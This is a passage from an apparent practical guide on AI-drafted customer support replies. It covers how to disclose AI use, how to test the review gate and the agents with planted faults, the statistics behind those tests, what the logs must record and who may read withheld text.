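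A shop that knows its agents miss many faults therefore has more reason to disclose AI use, and even more reason to improve the checking. A line such as "Tom Reed checked this reply" could make matters worse by reassuring customers about a check that took him a few seconds.

Telling customers that a reply used AI probably doesn't make them responsible for finding its mistakes. The tribunal in the Air Canada case refused to put that burden on the customer. A shop shouldn't count on a line such as "AI can make mistakes, so please verify this answer" to avoid paying a refund it promised.

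A disclosure that names the person who checked the reply makes it clearer who is responsible for it than a signature alone, because it describes what that person did. Some managers worry that disclosure blurs responsibility, but that risk comes mostly from vague wording. If an email says only that AI helped to write it, the customer may wonder whom to complain to, and the agent may feel less responsible for the text.

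A stronger objection to disclosure is that customers may like an answer less once they learn that AI wrote it, so a shop could lose goodwill by volunteering something the law doesn't require. The shop can measure this effect by adding the statement to a random half of its human-reviewed replies and comparing the ratings. If 80% of customers now rate replies as good, the shop needs about 1,100 rated replies in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, or about 6,500 in each half to detect a fall to 78%. It must not run this test on automatic replies to EU customers, because half of those replies would lack a required notice.

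Even a clear fall in the ratings wouldn't settle the question, because it could mean either that customers judge sound answers unfairly or that they had rated the replies highly because they thought a person had written them. The second explanation is a reason to keep the statement. The shop should also compare how often customers question an answer or point out a mistake, since ratings don't show this.

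The last objection is that nobody reads notices. The Commission calls this problem "banner blindness" and advises providers to fit disclosures to the context. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, although riskier subjects such as complaints, insurance and financial advice may need reminders. Regular customers will soon stop noticing a two-line statement under every email. That makes it less useful as a warning, but customers who wonder whether AI was used can still find out without asking.

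A short statement seems worth including when the customer is relying on something the AI system wrote. It takes little effort to add and avoids the awkwardness of customers discovering the AI use themselves, and the shop can remove it if a fair test shows that it does more harm than good. A shop that prefers to say nothing can defend that choice in the EU if its agents really check the drafts, but it must not claim that a person wrote them.

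### A rule for each kind of edit

The table proposes a default for each case. The automatic path appears for comparison.

| What happened to the draft | Duty to tell an EU customer | AI disclosure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent it without approval | Yes | "AI wrote and sent this reply. Nobody on our team has checked it." | The text, the gate result and the statement |
| The agent approved it unchanged | No, if the agent properly reviewed it | "AI wrote this reply. Tom Reed checked it and sent it." | The text, the agent and the time |
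| The agent edited it lightly | No, if the agent properly reviewed it | "AI helped to write this reply. Tom Reed checked it and sent it." | The draft and the sent version |
| The agent rewrote it substantially | No | None, but a truthful answer if the customer asks | The draft and the sent version |
| The agent wrote the reply alone | No | None | The agent's name, and that no AI text was used |

A reply should count as lightly edited if any of its claims or instructions to the customer still come from the AI draft, and as substantially rewritten if the agent has supplied them all and only a greeting or polite ending remains from the draft.

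The number of words an agent changes is a poor basis for deciding whether a reply should disclose AI use. Correcting "30 days" to "14 days" changes only one word, but it changes what the customer is told. Another agent might rephrase every sentence in a friendlier tone without altering the substance of any of the AI system's claims.

Software can compare the numbers, dates, conditions and instructions in the two versions, but it will misclassify some edits. When the result is unclear, the software should treat the edit as light, because a customer loses very little by reading that AI helped with a reply that Tom Reed mostly wrote. A smaller company could use two categories, AI text used and no AI text used, and accept that it will sometimes disclose more than it needs to.

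If a reply has several parts, the whole message gets the statement for the part with the most AI text, reworded if necessary to keep it true. Tom Reed's email includes the AI's parcel answer unchanged, but he wrote the refund paragraph himself, so "AI wrote this reply" would be false and the shop would use "AI helped to write this reply" instead. The shop could name the parts that came from AI, although few customers are likely to want that much detail about a delivery.

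The same rule applies to customer escalation notices. If the software inserts a fixed sentence that a person wrote, AI didn't generate that sentence, so it doesn't change the category of the reply.

### Wording and placement

A short statement can still mislead. Most of the problems below come from wording that was true somewhere else.

| Wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "This reply was generated automatically." | It is false if a person edited or approved the reply |
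| "AI may have been used in this message." | The customer still doesn't know whether it was |
| "Services on this website use AI." | It doesn't refer to this email |
| "Your support assistant" | An assistant could be a person |
| "This message uses an LLM." | Many customers won't know the abbreviation |
| "Written by Tom Reed" | The AI system wrote two of the three answers |
| "Our experts have verified every fact." | Nobody can promise that |

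On the automatic path, several of these would also fail the legal test. The European Commission considers general statements about a website, the word "assistant" and bare technical descriptions insufficient on their own. It also rejects a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions.

An automatic email should carry its statement at the top, as in the Commission's example of an email with an AI label, so that the customer knows nobody has checked the answer before she decides whether to act on it. On the human-gated path, the statement can go beside the signature, where she looks to see who sent the email. If the company isn't sure its review counts as proper, it should put the statement at the top there too.

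Some customers will ask directly: "Am I talking to a real person?" On the automatic path, the system has to answer truthfully that it is AI. On the human-gated path, the AI system shouldn't draft a reply to this question at all. If it writes in the support agent's voice, it may claim to be human, and if it describes itself, it will tell the customer that Tom Reed is a machine. He can answer in his own words:

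> Yes, I'm Tom, and I work on the support team. Our software drafted the answers about your parcel and your address, and I checked them before I sent them. I wrote the part about your refund myself.

He can say this only if he checked them. An agent who approved the draft without reading it would have to admit that.

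## Testing and monitoring the drafting path

A shop that tells customers "Tom Reed checked this reply" needs to know how many faults its support agents catch. It can find out by giving them drafts with known faults and counting how many they send. The result means little if the gate or the help-desk software is broken, so the shop should test the gate first, then the screens, then the agents.

The first two tests should be run in a copy of the help desk that can't reach customers. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar setup for AI-drafted replies to patients, separate from the live medical records, in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. Their software removed names and other identifying details from real messages but missed about 5% of them, so the researchers still treated every real message as personal data. A shop that tests with old customer emails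 should treat them as personal data too.

### Test 1: the same answers on both paths

The tester collects a fixed set of finished answers, perhaps 200, half of them sound and half with a known fault. The tester then runs each answer through the gate on both the automatic path and the human-gated path. The test needs finished answers because the model would write a different answer each time if it started from the customer's question.

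The status and reason code should match for every answer, except where the personal data check depends on who will read the draft. The tester can remove that difference by using a staff account with access to all the test records.

Half of the test answers must be faulty, because two gates that are both switched off will agree on every answer, and only the faulty ones can reveal that neither gate is working. Redpanda says its gate may fail to act because someone has disabled the gate or one of its checks, or because the model provider that handled the request isn't linked to it. The tester should also try every button that produces text, including "shorten" and "translate".

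If a language model does some of the checking, it may judge the same answer differently on two runs. Running each answer through the same path several times gives an estimate of this variation, so that testers don't mistake it for a difference between paths.

### Test 2: every reason code, a timeout and a partial redaction

The tester next forces each kind of failure and checks the reply box, the internal note if the case has one, and the message that arrives in a test mailbox.

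| What to force | Reply box | Internal note | Sent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support: ask about a rule that no article covers | Only the sound answers, with the open question beside the box | No invented rule | An answer with a source, or a named person and a deadline |
| Personal data: put another test customer's phone number in the order record | No number | The type of data only | No number |
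| Low confidence: lower the score by hand | The draft, with a warning beside it | None needed | No warning text |
| Harmful content: put an insult in the draft | Empty | The category only | No insult |
| Action beyond the system's authority: ask to cancel an order | No claim that the order is cancelled | Who must approve | No such claim before the cancellation is on record |
| Forbidden topic: ask about a legal dispute | Empty | The responsible team and an owner | A transfer notice only after someone accepts the case |
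| Self-harm or a threat: use an invented message | Empty | A named person, whom the software alerts at once | A reply from trained staff |
| Request for a person | Empty, with the sources beside it | None needed | No promise of "a human colleague" |
| Technical failure: switch off the parcel lookup | Empty, with a retry button beside it | The step that failed | No error message |
| Timeout: delay the gate beyond its limit | No draft that looks checked | The check that didn't finish | No unchecked draft sent automatically |
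| Partial redaction: mask an email address in a sound draft | The draft, with a warning beside it | No full address | Nothing, while {EMAIL} remains in the text |

The tester has to open the delivered email because the sending software may add a signature, quoted messages or an AI disclosure after the agent clicks "send". The timeout test needs a second run in which the late result arrives after a newer draft has appeared, to confirm that a "pass" for the old draft does not release the new one.

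### What 300 clean trials can show

If the tester forces 300 blocks and no block message appears in the reply box, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

To see why, imagine that the software fails in exactly 1% of cases. Each trial then has a 99% chance of going well, and the chance that all 300 go well is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the drafting path failed 1% of the time, about one in 20 runs of 300 trials would still have no failures. A higher failure rate would make a clean run rarer, so after 300 clean trials testers conventionally take 1% as the upper limit on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives almost the same limit. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this method to work out when a company could safely stop checking AI drafts. In one example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, so the company would first need 352 drafts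 in a row without an error.

In the earlier example, the gate withholds 78 answers per 1,000 messages. If 1% of those blocks fail at a shop with 10,000 messages a month, about eight block messages would end up in agents' reply boxes each month. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Sending the same email 300 times through the same software mostly repeats one trial, so the tester should vary the reason for withholding the answer, the language, the length of the message and the number of people using the system. An engineer can often learn more by checking in the code that the draft field is always empty when the gate withholds an answer.

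### Test 3: planted faults

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures their performance. US regulators also require clinical laboratories to process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them.

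In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite both precedents and propose planting flaws to test the people who review AI systems' work at AI companies. They report that no company has published such a test.

A support desk should use invented customers, because a planted refund rule in a real case could reach a real person. The test could run as follows:

1. The tester adapts an old email, creates a matching order record and writes a faulty draft.
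2. The test software gives the draft a "pass", so that the agent sees it even if the gate would have stopped it.
3. The case joins the agent's normal queue, and nothing on the screen identifies it as a test.
4. When the agent clicks "send", the mail server holds the message. The invented customer's address also belongs to the shop, so the email can't reach an outsider if the hold fails.
5. The software blocks refunds, cancellations and any other action on the case.
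6. The agent learns straight away that it was a test and what the fault was.

Before the first test, someone should send a harmless message to confirm that the hold works. The test cases must stay out of customer ratings and any data engineers use to improve the AI system.

The choice of planted errors strongly affects the test result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors by severity, and most systems caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. Both studies tested software, but a test that plants only blatant false statements would probably overstate how well human reviewers catch errors too.

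The faults should therefore range from obvious to subtle and include changed numbers, missing conditions and unanswered questions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can find an omission in an AI-written draft only by redoing the work. Support agents can find omissions more easily, since they can reread the customer's email and count the questions.

A planted fault counts as caught only if the agent's review would have kept it from reaching the customer. An agent who rewrites the greeting but leaves in a false refund rule has missed the fault. Some test drafts should be sound, because an agent who rejects every draft would catch every planted fault. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the AI reviewers' scores don't show how many sound passages they criticised.

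The tester should also insert some faulty answers before the gate and show agents only those that get through. This measures how well the gate and the agents work together, including whether they tend to miss the same faults.

### What 39 misses out of 60 mean

Suppose the agents send 39 of 60 planted faults. Their miss rate is 39 ÷ 60 = 65%. Another 60 faults would probably give a slightly different figure, just as 60 coin tosses rarely give exactly 30 heads. The typical size of this variation is

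√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points. Going twice that distance in each direction gives a range of roughly 53% to 77%. A more accurate formula, the Wilson interval, gives 52% to 76%. This is a 95% interval: if the shop repeated the test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true miss rate.

Even 52% is far above the 25% at which human review alone would match the gate in the earlier example, so the shop already has enough data to justify keeping the gate. Measuring the effect of training takes more data. The shop would need about 370 planted faults before the training and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55%.

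The calculation assumes the 60 results are independent. If three agents each saw 20 faults, one careless agent could change the total considerably, and the true range would be wider. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* allows for a similar problem by resampling whole papers rather than single errors when it calculates its intervals.

Each agent takes too few tests to be ranked. If an agent misses four faults out of five, the confidence interval for their miss rate is about 38% to 96%. Airports send screeners for more training if their monthly scores are too low, but a support desk with only a few tests per person should use the results to improve agents' screens and the training for everyone.

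### How testing changes the people it measures

Planted faults can make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that appeared in only 10% of ordinary images. In one experiment, 81 students looked for two letters, and the researchers added test images that always contained one of them. One letter appeared in 80% of the test images, and students' success at finding it in ordinary images rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their success with the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

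The result is a reason to vary the faults, although checking a refund rule is a different task from finding a letter. Agents who see only incorrect refund periods may get better at spotting those but not at noticing a skipped question.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the miss rate measured with planted faults may be too low. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. If 1% of the drafts that pass the gate are faulty, adding one planted fault per 100 drafts doubles the number of faults agents see. At that rate, a team that handles 500 drafts a day needs 12 working days to get through 60 planted faults. Planting them faster would save time but make the test less like ordinary work.

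### Live measures and what they hide

Planted faults show what happens to drafts the tester wrote. The shop also needs figures from real cases.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| False withholds | Sound answers that the gate withheld ÷ all sound answers | A gate that has stopped working also has a low rate |
| Overrides later judged right or wrong | Right or wrong overrides ÷ overrides that a second person checked | Agents who retype withheld text instead of recording an override |
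| Unedited sends | Drafts sent unchanged ÷ drafts shown | Whether anyone read them |
| Withheld questions left unanswered | Withheld questions with neither an answer nor a named person and deadline in the sent reply ÷ all withheld questions in answered cases | Questions the AI system never identified, and promises nobody kept |
| Time per case | Staff minutes until the problem is solved, including repeat contacts | Faults that customers haven't discovered yet |

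The gate's error rate can look very different depending on the denominator. In the earlier example, the gate withholds 48 of 960 sound answers, or 5%, but those 48 make up 62% of the 78 answers it withholds. A manager who hears only the second figure may want to switch the gate off. Estimating either figure requires reading a random sample of withheld answers, and estimating the 5% also requires a sample of answers that passed. Redpanda lets companies set a check to "detect", which records what it would have flagged without blocking anything. This is a safe way to try a stricter check, but not a safe way to relax one that protects personal data.

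Whoever judges an override should see the customer's question, the sources and the reply, but not the gate's verdict or the agent's name. If most overrides turn out right, the gate is probably too strict. But overrides don't include the false withholds that agents accepted, so the sample of withheld answers is still necessary.

For unanswered questions, a person should also reread some original emails to find any that the AI system never identified.

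Time per case is the easiest figure to misread. Lijo imagines two people checking the same AI-written brief. One finds two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. A stopwatch favours the second person, who has left the errors for someone else to find. Lijo therefore recommends reporting time beside the faults that got through, and calculating how expensive a fault must be to cancel the saving. If a new display saves one minute per case but lets through two more faulty replies per 1,000, the break-even point is

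1 ÷ 0.002 = 500 minutes

The display is worth using only if a faulty reply costs less than 500 minutes of work to put right.

### Good drafts or absent checking

Companies can easily misread a high rate of unedited sends as approval of the AI system. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates software that drafts messages to keep online fraudsters talking. People sent 69% of its suggestions unchanged, and the paper uses that share as a proxy for quality. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), security analysts reused an AI system's output in more than 90% of cases. The paper attributes this mainly to evidence that was easy to verify. That is plausible, but the reuse rate alone can't show how often the analysts checked the evidence.

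In the Alibaba experiment, Ni and colleagues found that agents sent more and more suggestions unedited over the four weeks, while the share they edited first stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that agents were getting used to the tool, but the same trend would appear if agents had begun to check less.

Asking agents how carefully they check drafts won't reliably show whether they catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI system that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign. When they missed those mistakes, they were often still highly confident.

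Planted faults help because the tester knows that every one of those drafts needed a change. Suppose two teams both send 80% of their drafts unedited:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts sent unedited | 80% | 80% |
| Planted faults missed | 6 of 60 (10%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Likely explanation | The drafts are good, and agents catch most exceptions | Agents often approve drafts without adequate checking |

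The miss rate also gives a rough estimate of how many drafts are faulty. If a careful audit finds 13 faulty replies per 1,000 that Team B sent from AI drafts, and the team misses 65% of faults, its agents probably received about 20 faulty drafts (13 ÷ 0.65). This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Comparing two displays fairly

The shop may want to know whether agents do better when the screen hides an unsupported answer completely or when it offers a button to open it. If agents choose the display themselves, the careful ones may prefer one and make it look better. If the shop changes the display for everyone in December, any difference could be due to Christmas orders.

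The software should choose a display at random for each case as soon as the gate withholds the answer. The case keeps that display even if it moves to a colleague or the customer writes again. The shop then compares all the cases assigned to each display, including those where nobody clicked the button. If it left those out, it would be comparing agents curious enough to click with everyone else.

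Alibaba assigned the AI system by agent rather than by case, which prevents habits learned with one version from affecting work with the other. Alibaba had 5,940 agents, but in a team of 12, differences between the two groups of six could easily outweigh the effect of the display, so assigning displays by case is usually better. The drawback is that an agent who learns from one display to look for missing questions will do so with the other too, which makes the displays seem more alike than they are.

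The shop should choose its main outcome before it starts. For this comparison, that could be the share of withheld questions that receive a correct answer or a proper handover. A reviewer who can't see which display the agent used should judge it. The shop should also record:

- false or unsupported claims in the sent reply;
- overrides, and whether they were right;
- staff time until the problem is solved;
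- repeat contacts about the same problem within three days;
- customer ratings.

Ratings alone can mislead. Access to Alibaba's AI system raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but it had no significant effect on how many customers returned with the same problem within three days. Customers rated only about 15% of chats.

The comparison may take a while because only 78 answers are withheld per 1,000 messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unanswered questions from 10% to 5%, the shop needs about 430 withheld questions for each display, or roughly 11,000 messages in total. Neither display may reveal personal data or hostile code, even for a test.

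### What the logs must hold

A log that stores only the sent message can't show whether the fault came from the AI system, the gate or the agent. For each reply, the shop needs:

- the customer message that the AI system answered, and the latest one the agent opened;
- every draft and its gate result, including attempts that failed;
- the display the agent saw, and when each draft, source or withheld answer appeared on the screen;
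- the agent's edits, overrides and approval;
- the exact message sent, its recipients and any AI disclosure;
- a mark on test cases that agents can't see;
- any fault discovered later, its severity and how long it took to find.

The last entry follows *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which also recommends recording what kind of human review took place and how much AI helped with it. This record is useful if a second AI system highlights passages for the agent, because the miss rate then partly reflects that system's performance.

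The tester should look for the forced failures from Test 2 in the log. Redpanda's audit log, for example, records the gate when Redpanda evaluates a check itself, but not when Amazon's Bedrock service enforces it. Staff have to look up Bedrock's blocks in a separate record of the request. A company that counts withheld answers using only the audit log would undercount them.

### Who may read withheld text

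Stored withheld text can contain exactly what the gate kept off the screen, so most staff should see only counts and reason codes. The following access rules are a proposal:

| Reader | Withheld text they may open |
|---|---|
| Support agent | Text that the display rules offer on request, in their own cases |
| Quality reviewer | A random sample of unsupported and low-risk answers |
| Privacy specialist | Answers withheld for personal data |
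| Security staff | Hostile code and attempts to manipulate the model |
| Engineer | Invented test cases, and a real text only with approval for a particular fault |

The software should record who opens withheld text, when and why. The shop should restrict access to the stored text even after removing names, because Gleason and colleagues' software missed 5% of them. It should delete the text after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless an investigation or a customer's complaint still needs it. It can keep the reason codes longer to follow trends.

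### Acceptance checklist

For each item, the reviewer should see a test result, a log entry or the screen itself rather than rely on a vendor's assurance. A failure on any of the first seven items is serious enough to switch off drafting until someone fixes it.

| | Check | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the same sound and faulty answers down both paths | The verdicts match, apart from differences in access rights, and the gate stops the faults it is meant to stop |
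| 2 | Switch the gate off in the test copy | No unchecked draft appears, whichever button the agent uses |
| 3 | Force every reason code | The reply box never contains a block message, and the agent can see the reason and the open question |
| 4 | Force a timeout and a partial redaction | Nothing unchecked looks checked, and no message goes out with a marker in it |
| 5 | Use an agent account with limited access | No draft, source or notice reveals data that the agent may not see |
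| 6 | Edit an approved draft, then add a new customer message | The software checks the final text and blocks sending until the agent has read the new message |
| 7 | Try to deliver a planted fault | The message stays inside the company, and no refund or other action follows |
| 8 | Escalate a question | One named person accepts it before the customer receives a promise |
| 9 | Ask for the agents' miss rate | The company has results from at least 60 varied faults, gives the interval, and meets a limit it set beforehand |
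| 10 | Ask for the five live measures | Each has a clear denominator, and people regularly check samples by hand |
| 11 | Pick ten sent replies | The log shows what AI wrote, what the agent changed, who approved it and what the customer was told about AI |
| 12 | Open a withheld answer without permission | The software refuses and records the attempt |

The company should repeat items 1 to 7 whenever it changes the model, the gate or the help-desk software, and plant new faults after any change to what agents see.
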